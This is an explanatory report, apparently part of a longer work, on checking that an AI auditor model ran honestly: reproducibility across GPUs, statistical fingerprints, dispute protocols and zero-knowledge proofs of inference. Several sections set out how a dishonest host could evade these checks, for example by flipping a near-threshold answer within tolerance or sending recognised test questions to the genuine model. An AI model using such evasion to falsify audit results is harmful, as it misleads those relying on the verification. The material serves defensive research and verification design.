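Rerunning a job after a crash or on another machine is useful only if two honest runs give the same answer. Ordinary language-model software does not guarantee this, even when it always picks the most probable token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave one prompt 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model, and got 80 different texts. If two rivals' machines disagreed like this, neither side could tell whether the cause was rounding differences or tampering.

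### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store fractions with a fixed number of digits and round off the rest, so the result of adding three numbers can depend on which two the computer adds first:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

The exact sum in the first bracket has 22 digits, but the usual format keeps about 16, so the 0.1 is lost before the subtraction. A short program in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds up the same eight numbers 10,000 times, shuffling them each time. The total should always be zero, but the program gets 102 different totals. Language models usually store their weights in 16-bit formats that keep only two or three digits, though GPUs often add up the products computed from them at higher precision.

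### From rounding to a different answer

Most of a model's work is matrix multiplication, in which each result is the sum of thousands of products. A GPU performs each operation with a small program, or kernel, that divides the work among its cores. The kernels that run a language model combine partial sums in a set order, so the order in which the cores finish doesn't affect the result. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times, all the results were identical. This is evidence against the common explanation that answers vary because the cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results in that order.

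That order depends on the batch size, which is the number of inputs the GPU processes together. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums, but in a small batch some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and adds the parts at the end. Multiplying one row of a matrix alone therefore gave a different result from multiplying it along with 2,047 other rows. In a chatbot service, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests, so the same question can get different answers.

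*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) and *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describe further causes. The table lists the main ones and what the job manifest could specify for each.

| What differs between runs | How it changes the numbers | What the manifest could fix |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Kernels add in a different order | Eight documents per batch, padded to 2,000 tokens |
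| Other documents in the batch | In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, they can affect which weights a token uses | The order of the documents and the contents of each batch |
| Number of GPUs | One common way of adding results across GPUs uses an order that depends on a token's place in the batch | The number of GPUs and the method of combining results |
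| Software version | A new library may choose other kernels | The hash of the software image |
| GPU model | Chips use different kernels and may round combined operations differently | The exact GPU model |
| Faulty memory | A stored bit changes | Error-correcting memory switched on |

Alves and colleagues discovered the last cause when a defective memory module spoiled their own tests.

These differences are usually tiny and change the model's choice of token only when two candidates are nearly tied. But the model uses its earlier tokens to choose the next one, so one change can alter everything that follows. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, then repeated them in the changing batches of a busy service. They compared the first 512 tokens of each answer. The two answers typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but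 after the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately. In the Thinking Machines experiment, the texts agreed for 102 tokens before they split, according to the blog post *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*.

The auditor model in the worked example writes only YES or NO, so a rounding error in one document can't spread to the others. If the manifest let the model reason in writing first, one changed word might lead it to another conclusion. A checker can avoid this by feeding the original text back into the model and computing which token it would have chosen at each position, so that a disagreement at one position doesn't affect the next. This also takes less time, because models often read text three to five times faster than they write it.

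### Making the runs bit-exact

An audit can remove the largest cause of disagreement with almost no loss of speed by processing the documents in the same fixed batches every time. On the same GPU model and software, ordinary kernels should then give bit-exact results. A commercial service can't do this without slowing down severely, because its requests arrive at unpredictable times. Most of the published work is therefore about getting identical answers when batches change.

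Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add up each input's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 runs of the large Qwen model produced the same 1,000-token text, according to slides from UNC Charlotte. SGLang, a common serving engine, has since built on them (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025).

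The kernels are slow because they don't use the splitting that keeps every core busy. On an H100, Gond and colleagues measured 194 trillion operations per second with the new matrix kernel and 527 trillion with Nvidia's standard one. Over whole workloads, SGLang's throughput fell by 24 to 36% in deterministic mode.

LLM-42, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, keeps the fast kernels and corrects their output. The engine generates a few dozen tokens normally, then passes them through the model again in a group of fixed size. The kernels' order of addition depends on the size of the input, so this second pass always adds in the same order. The engine keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the second pass's token at that point, and continues from there. Each second pass confirms at least one new token, so the process can't get stuck. When every request needed identical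 output, the engine had to recompute between 0 and 11% of the tokens, depending on the workload.

Alves and colleagues, at the company Eigen Labs, control the whole stack by fixing the GPU model, driver and software versions and using their own kernels, which add numbers in pairs along a fixed tree. They ran 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines and hashed each prompt together with the model's scores and tokens. Across 10,000 runs every hash matched, even when they varied the batch size by 20%. If mismatches are random, this implies with 95% confidence that fewer than about three runs in 10,000 would differ. They do not name the model they tested, so the method's low overhead may not carry over to a 32-billion-parameter auditor.

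| Method | Test | Result | Speed cost | Different GPU models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Qwen3-235B, one prompt, 1,000 runs | All identical | Matrix kernel 63% slower on an H100 | Results may differ |
| LLM-42 | Llama-3.1-8B on H100s, 4,096 requests in each of eight workloads | Identical by design | 2% when one request in 11 needs it, about 40% at worst when all do | Speed tests on H100 only |
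| EigenAI | Unnamed model, two H100 machines, 10,000 runs | All identical | 1.8% longer response time | No match between A100 and H100 |

The A100 is the generation before the H100. The two chips' scores differed by only about one part in ten million, but even that changes the hash. Gensyn, a company that distributes machine-learning work among computers it doesn't control, tries to prevent such differences in its Verde system with reproducible operators, which impose one order of floating-point operations on every chip. The approach is plausible because the common standard for floating-point numbers prescribes the exact result of each addition and multiplication. Alves and colleagues also cite investigations that trace differences between GPU generations mainly to software. However, an order that suits one chip will probably slow another down.

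Integer arithmetic avoids the problem because whole numbers give the same sum in any order. Software can round weights and intermediate results to 8-bit integers and add the products in a 32-bit register. Each product is at most 16,384, so the register can add up more than 130,000 of them without overflowing, far more than a typical sum in a language model needs. But the model contains steps such as exponentials and square roots, for which the software needs fixed tables or approximations. The rounding also changes the model's answers, so the parties would have to retest the model in integer form before agreeing on it.

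### Accepting small differences

When two machines can't match bit for bit, a checker can test whether their difference is small enough to be honest rounding. Karvonen and colleagues propose two measures. The first, Token-DiFR, uses the fact that many engines make random choices by adding noise to the model's scores. For each candidate token $i$ the engine computes

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's score, $T$ the temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice is) and $g_i$ a random number derived from the seed. It then picks the token with the highest $z_i$. A checker with the same seed knows every $g_i$. If the host reports token $t^*$ and the checker's own run prefers $\hat t$, the measure is the gap

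$$\delta = z_{\hat t} - z_{t^*}.$$

The gap is zero when they agree and grows as the reported token becomes less plausible. The checker caps extreme values and averages the gaps over many tokens.

Activation-DiFR compares activations, the thousands of numbers a model computes internally for each token. Each machine multiplies its activation vector, $a$ or $\hat a$, by the same random matrix $P$, which compresses it to a fingerprint of 2 to 32 numbers in most of the tests. The checker then measures the distance between the fingerprints, $\lVert Pa - P\hat a \rVert$. An older method, TOPLOC, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last layer and packs them into a polynomial.

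The researchers collected about a million tokens in each of nine configurations of three open models. The table gives results for the hardest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters. Detection scores run from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect) and count only tests that wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest batches. Each entry is the smallest number of tokens tested that gave a score of at least 0.99.

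| Change | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 1,000 | 4 |
| Working memory of the text rounded to 8 bits | 10,000 | 16 |
| Wrong random seed | 100 | Not detected |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Not detected with 10,000 | Not detected with 16 |

The headline claim for Token-DiFR, that it detects 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens, leaves out the 1% limit on false accusations. Even 1% may be too high for rivals who run a test every month.

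According to Karvonen and colleagues, TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect small changes such as rounded weights. A detector they trained on TOPLOC's data identified 4-bit weights after a few tokens, but it needed more data than their own method, Activation-DiFR. When the original run used an A100 and the check used an H200, detecting 8-bit working memory took 32 bytes per token with TOPLOC and 7.25 with Activation-DiFR. For the 20 million tokens in the worked example, that is 640 MB against 145 MB, a difference that hardly matters to an audit.

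None of the controlled tests used a different model or a changed prompt. The closest evidence on prompts comes from a survey of five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Two services that diverged from the reference were using an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap, but the survey doesn't report an error rate. A completely different model should be easier to detect than a rounded copy of the agreed one, but a copy lightly retrained to overlook one topic could be harder.

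Rivals would also have to agree which differences count as honest before signing the manifest, because a baseline that allows more variation makes cheating harder to detect. One configuration ran the 30-billion-parameter model at the agreed precision but in another common software library. The differences were as large as those from using 8-bit working memory, which the researchers classed as a violation, so they left that configuration out of their main baseline.

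### One document near the threshold

These tests suit a customer who suspects a provider of saving money with a cheaper model, because the provider would cheat on many requests and the evidence would accumulate. They are less suited to an audit, where an inspected party with something to hide needs to change only one answer.

Suppose the host runs the agreed model honestly but changes its answer on document 4,217 from YES to NO. The model gave YES a probability of 0.62 and NO nearly all the rest, so the two scores differ by about 0.5. Changing the answer raises the average gap over 10,000 answers by 0.00005. In the DiFR tests, honest runs of the 30-billion-parameter model on an A100 had an average gap of 0.02, which is 400 times as large. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that with batches of this size, Token-DiFR checks the batch as a whole and not each text in it. The altered chat templates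 described earlier would also pass, since they change the answer only when the trigger phrase appears.

Activation fingerprints are sensitive enough to check each document, because 16 tokens can reveal a small change and every document has 2,000. But they show only that someone ran the agreed model on the text. A host can compute correct fingerprints and still report a false answer. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider using a degraded model would also have to run the correct one to produce the fingerprints, which removes the saving. Losing that saving doesn't deter a state, which can easily pay for 53 more minutes on a GPU.

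The checker therefore has to compare every answer. If the two machines may differ slightly, it also needs a rule for documents on which they disagree. Let $d$ be the model's score for YES minus its score for NO, so that the probability of YES is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}.$$

Suppose the checker accepts a NO from the host whenever its own $d$ is no higher than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A dishonest host can then report NO for any document up to that point, so the tolerance raises the agreed threshold of 0.5 in the host's favour:

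| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Highest probability of YES that the host can report as NO |
|---|---|
| 0 | just under 0.50 |
| 0.125 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.98 |

The tolerance must allow for differences between honest runs. In the DiFR tests on two 8-billion-parameter models, one token in a thousand had a gap of at least 0.12 to 0.23, depending on the configuration. When the 30-billion-parameter model ran on an A100 and the check on an H200, the figure was 4.0, compared with 0.01 when both used an H200. These gaps are only a rough guide to YES/NO scores, because they come from generated text, where the rules for choosing tokens can enlarge them, but a tolerance of 4 would make the audit worthless.

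The host can also exploit permitted differences without reporting anything false. If the manifest allows three GPU models and twenty batch sizes, the host can try 60 configurations on a borderline document and use any that gives NO. The steps between possible scores can be large. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the program computes its final scores in that format and they lie in that range, a document with $d = 0$ has a probability of exactly 0.5 and counts as a violation, but if rounding lowers $d$ by one step, the probability falls to 0.47 and the document counts as clean.

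One remedy is to lower the threshold by the size of the tolerance. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the parties would flag every document above 0.44, so that a host could not hide one above 0.5 even by using the whole tolerance. The lower threshold would also cause more false alarms for an honest party. If it increased the number of wrongly flagged documents by a quarter, the party's risk of a false "violation" would rise from 63% to 71%.

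The parties could instead add a third verdict, "borderline", for collections whose highest score falls between 0.4 and 0.6. Rounding could still move a score across either edge of that range, but small differences could no longer turn "violation" directly into "clean". The verdict would then carry about 1.6 bits instead of one. A borderline verdict would have to lead to a demanding follow-up, such as a check by a second agreed model or a visit by human inspectors. Otherwise, a guilty party would reword its documents until they scored in that range.

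Requiring bit-exact runs removes the tolerance. It is also the easiest remedy for this audit, since the manifest can fix the GPU model, the software and the contents of each batch. The two machines should compare a hash of all 10,000 scores, because a single verdict bit could match by chance even if one machine had run the wrong model. Before signing, both sides should repeat the job many times on several machines of the chosen type to check that the hashes agree. Exact repetition also lets a guilty party rehearse more reliably, so the parties still need a seed drawn after the commitment.

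Requiring bit-exact results conflicts with the earlier proposal to accept a verdict only if an American and a Chinese machine both produce it. If even two generations of Nvidia chips fail to match, chips from different makers are unlikely to match. The parties could require identical hashes from two machines with the same GPU and use the third verdict, "borderline", when they compare different makers' chips. If one maker's machine produced "clean" and the other's "borderline", the result would be "borderline".

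## Checking a verdict by recomputing it

Unlike an attestation report, a second run can provide evidence without requiring trust in the host's machine or in the secrecy of a signing key, when honest runs of the same job always give identical results. If two machines return the same hash of all 10,000 scores and at least one of them ran the job honestly, the scores are right, even if nobody knows which one did.

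The second machine has to read the documents. The inspected party already has them and can download the weights, so it can expose a false "violation" on its own computers. The relying party can't do the same, so its checking machine needs as much guarding as a jointly held auditor would.

If the parties have a guarded room, they could run the audit there just once. A second run is still useful if each side trusts a different machine in the room, such as one from its own country's supplier. It is also useful if the room is too small for the whole job, so that the host does the work outside and the guarded machine checks part of it.

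### How many documents to check

In the second case, the host first commits to all 10,000 scores with a hash tree. The parties then draw a random sample, using a number that neither can steer, and the guarded machine recomputes the scores of those documents. A host that knew the sample earlier could falsify only the other scores. If the host altered $k$ of $N$ scores and the checker recomputes $n$, the chance of finding at least one alteration is

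$$P = 1 - \binom{N-k}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n} \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^k.$$

| Documents recomputed | GPU time | 1 score altered | 10 altered | 100 altered (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.6 minutes | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 5 minutes | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 27 minutes | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the runs are bit-exact, checking one or two documents would probably reveal that a host ran a cheaper model, because rounded or retrained weights would change almost every score. Sampling is much less likely to catch a host that ran the agreed model and changed one answer. Even if the host did this every month, samples of 300 would have only a 31% chance of catching it within a year.

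Under the "any single document" rule, checking a clean verdict therefore requires a full recomputation. This takes another 53 minutes on a GPU of the same type, so the guarded room will cost far more than the computing. Checking a "violation" only requires recomputing the flagged document, which takes a third of a second.

### Finding the first disagreement

If the American and Chinese machines in the guarded room give different verdicts on document 4,217, rerunning the job on both would only repeat the disagreement. A dispute search can identify which machine is wrong, using a referee with far less computing power than either. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) includes a protocol of this kind, which assumes that at least one of two competing machines is honest.

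If the auditor model processes a document in 4,000 operations, such as matrix multiplications, the search goes as follows:

1. After each operation, each machine hashes all the values that later operations will need. It then commits to the list of 4,000 hashes.
2. The referee compares the two machines' hashes after operation 2,000. If they match, it continues with the second half of the list, and otherwise with the first half.
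3. It keeps halving the list. After twelve rounds ($2^{12} = 4{,}096$) one operation is left, for which the machines agree on the inputs and disagree on the output.
4. A machine gives the referee those inputs and the weights for that operation. The referee checks the inputs against the agreed hash and the weights against the job manifest.
5. The referee performs the operation and sees which machine's output was wrong.

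A machine that does not answer loses the dispute. The largest operation is probably under 1% of the work on one document, so an ordinary server could do it in about a tenth of a second. The parties could continue the search inside the operation, down to a single number, the sum of about 5,000 products. The 1970s processor that Kütt and Glaser proposed for warhead inspections could probably check that sum, including its hashes, within minutes. The referee would have to stay in the guarded room, because an early operation can take the text itself as input.

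The search doesn't save the checker any work, since the checker has to run the whole job before it can object. The search also requires both machines to produce results that match bit for bit. If the American and Chinese chips round differently, honest runs on the two will differ almost from the first operation.

### Disputes between machines that round differently

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets limits on how far two outputs may differ instead of comparing their hashes. The host publishes a hash of its result, and the result becomes final unless a challenger objects within a set time. In a dispute, the host splits the model's operations into blocks. The challenger recomputes them and picks the first block where the two outputs differ by more than the limit. They repeat this process within that block until one operation is left.

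The protocol uses two kinds of limit. The first follows from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. If a chip adds $n$ numbers $x_i$, whose exact sum is $s$, and gets $\hat s$, the error is at most about

$$|\hat s - s| \le n u \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i|, \qquad u = 2^{-24} \text{ for 32-bit numbers.}$$

This is the worst case, in which every rounding error has the same sign. If the errors are independent, $4\sqrt{n}$ can replace $n$ with more than 99.9% confidence, which makes the limit about 18 times tighter for a sum of 5,000 terms. To set the second limit, Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs per model on four types of Nvidia GPU, recorded how far each operation's outputs differed between chips, and tripled the largest differences. For language models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

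An output outside the theoretical limit is enough to find the host at fault. If the output is within that limit, a committee with an honest majority repeats only that operation and votes on whether the output is within the measured limit. Two rivals would need a neutral committee member to break a tie.

To test the limits, Yao and colleagues acted as a dishonest host and nudged the model's intermediate values as far as each limit allowed, trying to make it output a different word. On Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, up to 2.4% of these attacks succeeded under the theoretical limit for independent errors. None succeeded under the measured limit, which also caused no false alarms on 1,000 inputs that were run honestly.

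These results are less reassuring for an audit. The attacked word typically trailed the model's first choice by about 20 points of score, and attacks within the measured limit closed only about 0.8 points of that gap. But in document 4,217, YES leads NO by only 0.5 points. If the result carries over to the auditor model, a host could stay within the limit and still report NO for any document with a YES probability up to 0.69, or up to about 0.89 if the limit were three times looser. Yao and colleagues suggest fixing a tie-break rule in advance for near-ties. An audit would be safer with a wider "borderline" band, from about 0.3 to 0.7 instead of 0.4 to 0.6.

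The protocol adds little computation. The settings it needs slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3%. Disputes over four models took 11 to 13 rounds with two-way splits, and the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times the computation of one run. Splitting into twelve blocks cut the rounds to about three. By comparison, running every job on two or three machines would permanently double or triple the computation.

This saving depends on most results going unchecked. Yao and colleagues rely on random audits, volunteer challengers and fines, and give 5% as an example of the share of results that need checking. They set aside subtle tampering because they expect it to cost the host more than the job's fee. A state hiding a treaty violation doesn't care about the fee, so its rival would have to recompute every audit and could use the search only to settle disagreements.

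### Opening a few numbers

The main protocol of Anchuri and colleagues avoids rerunning the model. The host commits to the model's weights and to every activation from the run. The checker then picks a random number in the final layer and asks the host to reveal it, along with the activations and weights that produced it. It checks one equation,

$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij} a_i\Big),$$

in which $a_j$ is the chosen activation, $a_i$ are the activations that feed into it, $w_{ij}$ are the weights between them and $\phi$ is a simple fixed function. Next it picks one of the $a_i$ at random and checks that in the same way, and it continues back to the input. The path has to reach the input because the early layers of two related models can be nearly identical.

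They compared the method with zkLLM, which proves every step cryptographically, on Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

| | Opening one path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Host's extra time | 5.8 milliseconds to commit | 388 seconds |
| Size of the evidence | about 3.4 MB | 183 kB |
| Checking time | 12 milliseconds | 2.4 seconds |

In exchange, the method gives a weaker guarantee, called other-model soundness. It covers a host that runs a different model and commits honestly to that model's activations. In tests, the method could distinguish Llama-2-7B from its chat version, although their weights are very similar. The tests also included attempts to forge activations that would pass the check. On the chat model, none of about 3.5 million paths through the forgeries came close to passing.

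A host that runs the right model and falsifies one number is harder to catch. If a layer has $N$ numbers, a single path finds the false one with probability at most $1/N$. Llama-2-7B has layers of 4,096 numbers, so a 95% chance of finding it would take about 12,300 paths. If the paths shared no data, at 3.4 MB each they would total 42 GB for one document. That is three times the size of the model, so it would be easier to rerun the model.

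Anchuri and colleagues argue that their guarantee extends to arbitrary cheating when a model has only two possible outputs, as the auditor does. That is hard to reconcile with the $1/N$ limit, which also applies to a model that answers only YES or NO. They leave protection against arbitrary cheating by language models as an open problem. The relying party would also learn something about the documents from the opened activations. A small zero-knowledge proof for each path could plausibly hide the activations, but Anchuri and colleagues have not built this.

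### Random checks on a secret model

The methods so far assume that the checker is allowed to have the weights. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) addresses commercial services that keep their weights secret. The provider publishes a hash of its full-precision model and sends with every answer a commitment to the scores from which it chose each word. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's. After receiving an answer, it identifies itself and demands a proof of how far the committed scores lie from those of the full-precision model. An honest provider's rounding rarely produces large distances, whereas a cheaper model often does.

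The number of requests to audit follows from

$$n = \frac{\log \eta}{\log(1 - \alpha q)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of requests on which the provider cheats, $q$ is the chance that an audit of one such request exposes it, and $\eta$ is the acceptable chance of missing the fraud. With $\alpha = 10\%$, $q = 1\%$ and $\eta = 5\%$, about 3,000 requests are enough. In tests on four open models, one audit detected weights rounded to 8 bits with a probability of 1.3 to 10.3%, and a smaller substitute model with a probability of 42 to 99%. The estimated rate of false alarms was below one in 100,000, but this is an extrapolation from a few thousand requests.

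Honest providers lost at most 1% of their throughput. The proofs are slow, however, and the prototype's were not cryptographic. Instead, Guo and colleagues recomputed the answers on a CPU inside an Intel enclave, which took 400 to 900 times as long as the original GPU run. At that rate, proving the whole 53-minute audit would take 15 to 33 days. The relying party would also again have to trust Intel's signature.

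Guo and colleagues assume a provider that cheats on at least a tenth of its requests to save money. If a host cheats on one document in 10,000, the same formula puts the number of audited requests at about three million. Their proof that a provider gains nothing by committing to false scores also assumes a fixed computing budget, which wouldn't constrain a state.

### Testing through the interface alone

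A customer without weights, commitments or cooperation can still send questions and study the answers. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, identified models by their answers to prompts such as "name a random number between 1 and 100". This works because models are poor at choosing randomly, and each tends to repeat different answers. He put ten such tasks in four languages to 165 models through OpenRouter, which resells access to many providers, for \$34 in total. One supposedly proprietary flagship was indistinguishable from an open Qwen model.

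To test whether a service runs the model it advertises, the customer compares the service's answers with those of a copy the customer trusts. With all 40 combinations of task and language, the equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning that at one setting the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. With about 120 questions, the rate was 10.6%. A rival that ran the full test monthly on a genuine model at that 7.3% setting would have about a 60% chance of making at least one false accusation a year.

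*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for a provider that uses a cheaper model for only some requests. The tester runs the advertised model on their own computer and measures how unlikely each returned text is under that model. The tester then adjusts for settings that an honest provider may have changed and counts the answers that remain very unlikely. In 13 of 16 experimental settings, a test with 200 requests had at least a 69% chance of detecting a provider that substituted 10% of its answers. Up to 6.9% of tests on an honest provider raised a false alarm.

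In another setting, the provider substituted the previous release of the same model, served by its developer. The test never detected this at 10% substitution, even with 400 requests, and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. A copy of the auditor model retrained to overlook one topic would probably be at least as hard to detect, because it could behave exactly like the original on every other question.

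Bruckner considers a provider that recognises published test questions and sends only those to the genuine model. He recommends rewording the questions each time, and argues that a provider able to imitate the model on any question might as well run it. That argument also assumes that the provider wants to save money. The relying party has almost nothing to test, because it receives only one bit a month, and the auditor's answers to any extra questions would not show how the host had processed the 10,000 documents.

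## Proving the computation with cryptography alone

Recomputation needs a guarded room because the second machine has to read the documents. With a proof of inference, the inspected party can run the auditor model on its own computers, keep the documents there, and send the relying party only the verdict and a proof file. The relying party checks the file on its own computer, without needing an attestation report, a seal or a neutral site, and without having to trust the chip maker. If a sabotaged GPU computed a wrong score, the proof would fail.

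### What the proof has to guarantee

The inspected party has to prove a statement such as "I hold 10,000 documents whose hash tree has the root in the job manifest, and the agreed model and decision rule give 'clean' on them." *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines the two properties that matter here. A proof system is sound if a cheating prover with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. It is zero-knowledge if the proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true.

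The audit needs both soundness, which protects the relying party from a false verdict, and zero knowledge, which protects the inspected party's documents. The proof doesn't have to hide the weights, because they are public. Developers have mostly designed these proofs for the reverse case, in which a company wants to hide its weights and the customer already knows the question and the answer.

### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

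Most of a model's work is matrix multiplication. Suppose that in one step it multiplies activations $A$ by weights $B$:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The inspected party claims that the product of the matrices is $C$. The relying party can test this claim without multiplying the matrices by using the sumcheck protocol, published in 1992.

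1. The relying party picks two random numbers, say $r=3$ and $s=2$, and blends the entries of $C$ into one value:
$$(1-r)(1-s)\cdot 19+(1-r)s\cdot 22+r(1-s)\cdot 43+rs\cdot 50=121.$$
2. Blending the rows of $A$ with $r$ gives 7 and 8, and blending the columns of $B$ with $s$ gives 7 and 9. If $C$ is right, $7\times 7+8\times 9$ must also be 121. A real model has thousands of terms in this sum, and the next two steps avoid adding them up.
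3. The inspected party draws a straight line through each pair of values, $a(t)=7+t$ and $b(t)=7+2t$, so that $t=0$ gives the first term of the sum and $t=1$ the second. It sends the product $g(t)=a(t)\,b(t)=49+21t+2t^2$. The relying party checks that $g(0)+g(1)=49+72=121$.
4. The relying party picks a random $t$, say 5, and computes $g(5)=204$. It then checks that $a(5)\,b(5)=12\times 17=204$.

Suppose the inspected party had changed the 50 to 51. Step 1 would give 127, so it would have to send a different polynomial in step 3, such as $52+21t+2t^2$. This polynomial passes step 3 but gives 207 in step 4, where the true product is still 204. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so the cheat works only if the random $t$ is one of them. Real systems calculate modulo a large prime, which limits the size of the numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof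 system of the same name that draws these random numbers from about $2^{124}$ possible values.

Each round halves the number of terms, so a product with 5,120 terms per sum takes 13 rounds. At the end, the relying party needs one blended value of $A$ and one of $B$. It checks the value of $B$ against a commitment to the weights. The activations $A$ are the output of the previous operation, so the blended value of $A$ becomes a new claim about that operation, and the procedure repeats until it reaches the input text.

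The inspected party can compute each random number itself by hashing everything it has sent so far, so the relying party doesn't have to be online to pick it. This is known as the Fiat–Shamir method. As with the seed, a cheat could then keep trying until it got lucky numbers, so each attempt must have a very small chance of success. Solberg puts that chance at $2^{-103}$. After $2^{80}$ attempts, a cheat would still have about one chance in 8 million.

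### Tables for the steps that are not sums

A model also contains exponentials, square roots and rounding, which don't fit into the sumcheck protocol directly. For these, the parties agree on tables that list the correct output for every input. The inspected party then proves that every input-output pair it used appears in a table.

Suppose the model used the entries 3, 3 and 5, where each number stands for such a pair. The inspected party states how often it used each entry, and the relying party compares two sums at a random $Z$:

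$$\frac{1}{Z-3}+\frac{1}{Z-3}+\frac{1}{Z-5}=\frac{2}{Z-3}+\frac{1}{Z-5}.$$

A value that isn't in the table, such as 4, would add $\frac{1}{Z-4}$ to the left side, and no combination of table entries could match it. Similarly, to prove rounding, the inspected party divides a sum by a power of two and uses a table to show that the remainder lies within the allowed range.

Sumcheck lets matrix products be proved with little computation, so these other steps account for much of the proving work. According to Solberg, a proof for one text of 16,384 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 700 billion table lookups. Attention, the step in which the model compares each token with all earlier ones, makes up about half the work at that length.

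### Commitments and the final check

The hash tree described earlier commits a party to a file, but a random check of a few pieces would probably miss one changed weight. Proof systems therefore encode the weights as a longer list of values before hashing them. Sable treats each block of weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and records the polynomial's value at twice as many points as there are weights. If two blocks differ in even one weight, their lists differ at more than half of the points. Each proof then opens every block's list at 153 random points.

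The relying party replays the random numbers, checks short equations like those above, and verifies the opened values against the roots of the hash trees. It must get the root for the weights and a hash of all tables and constants from a source other than the inspected party. Solberg warns that a server that supplies the hash of tables and constants "chooses the tables". Since the weights are public, both rivals can compute the root and the hash themselves and add them to the job manifest.

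### From zkLLM to FlashProve and Sable

zkLLM (2024) could already prove models of up to 13 billion parameters. NanoZK splits a model into layers, proves each separately, and links the proofs with hashes. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, measured complete layers only for a very small model. For GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, he projects about 14 minutes if one GPU proves the twelve layers in turn. The two systems from November 2026 handle models of a useful size.

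| System | Model and text length | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Zero-knowledge? | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Up to 13 billion parameters, about 2,000 tokens | A100 GPU | Under 15 minutes | 183 kB at 7 billion parameters | Yes | An approximate version |
| NanoZK | One layer of a tiny model (width 128) | One CPU | 94 seconds | About 83 kB for twelve layers | Yes; can also hide the input | A version with 16-bit tables |
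| FlashProve | 400-billion-parameter mixture of experts, 1,024 tokens | One H100 GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 18.8 MB | Yes, for the weights | An integer version, exactly |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | No | An integer version, exactly |

Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a proof takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Proving took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software needs to read the same text. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA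 escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens on the same model. FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster, although some of the gain may come from hardware.

Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model. According to Solberg, zkLLM's proofs take 40 to 64 times as long as Sable's per parameter and token. Part of that difference comes from Sable's newer GPU, because zkLLM's figures are for an A100.

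A start-up called Attestable claims similar speeds. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes the figures as alpha results from a single H100, with texts of up to 16,000 tokens. The company has not published its code, so a rival could not rely on these figures.

### What a proof of the worked example would cost

Reading 20 million tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model comes to $6.4\times 10^{17}$ parameter-tokens. The table gives the time per parameter-token in picoseconds (trillionths of a second) because it is so small.

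| System | Time per parameter-token | Whole audit on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | About 30 ps, from Solberg's comparison | About 220 days |
| Sable, four 4,096-token texts at once | 0.48 ps | 3.6 days |
| Sable, one 16,384-token text | 0.75 ps | 5.6 days |

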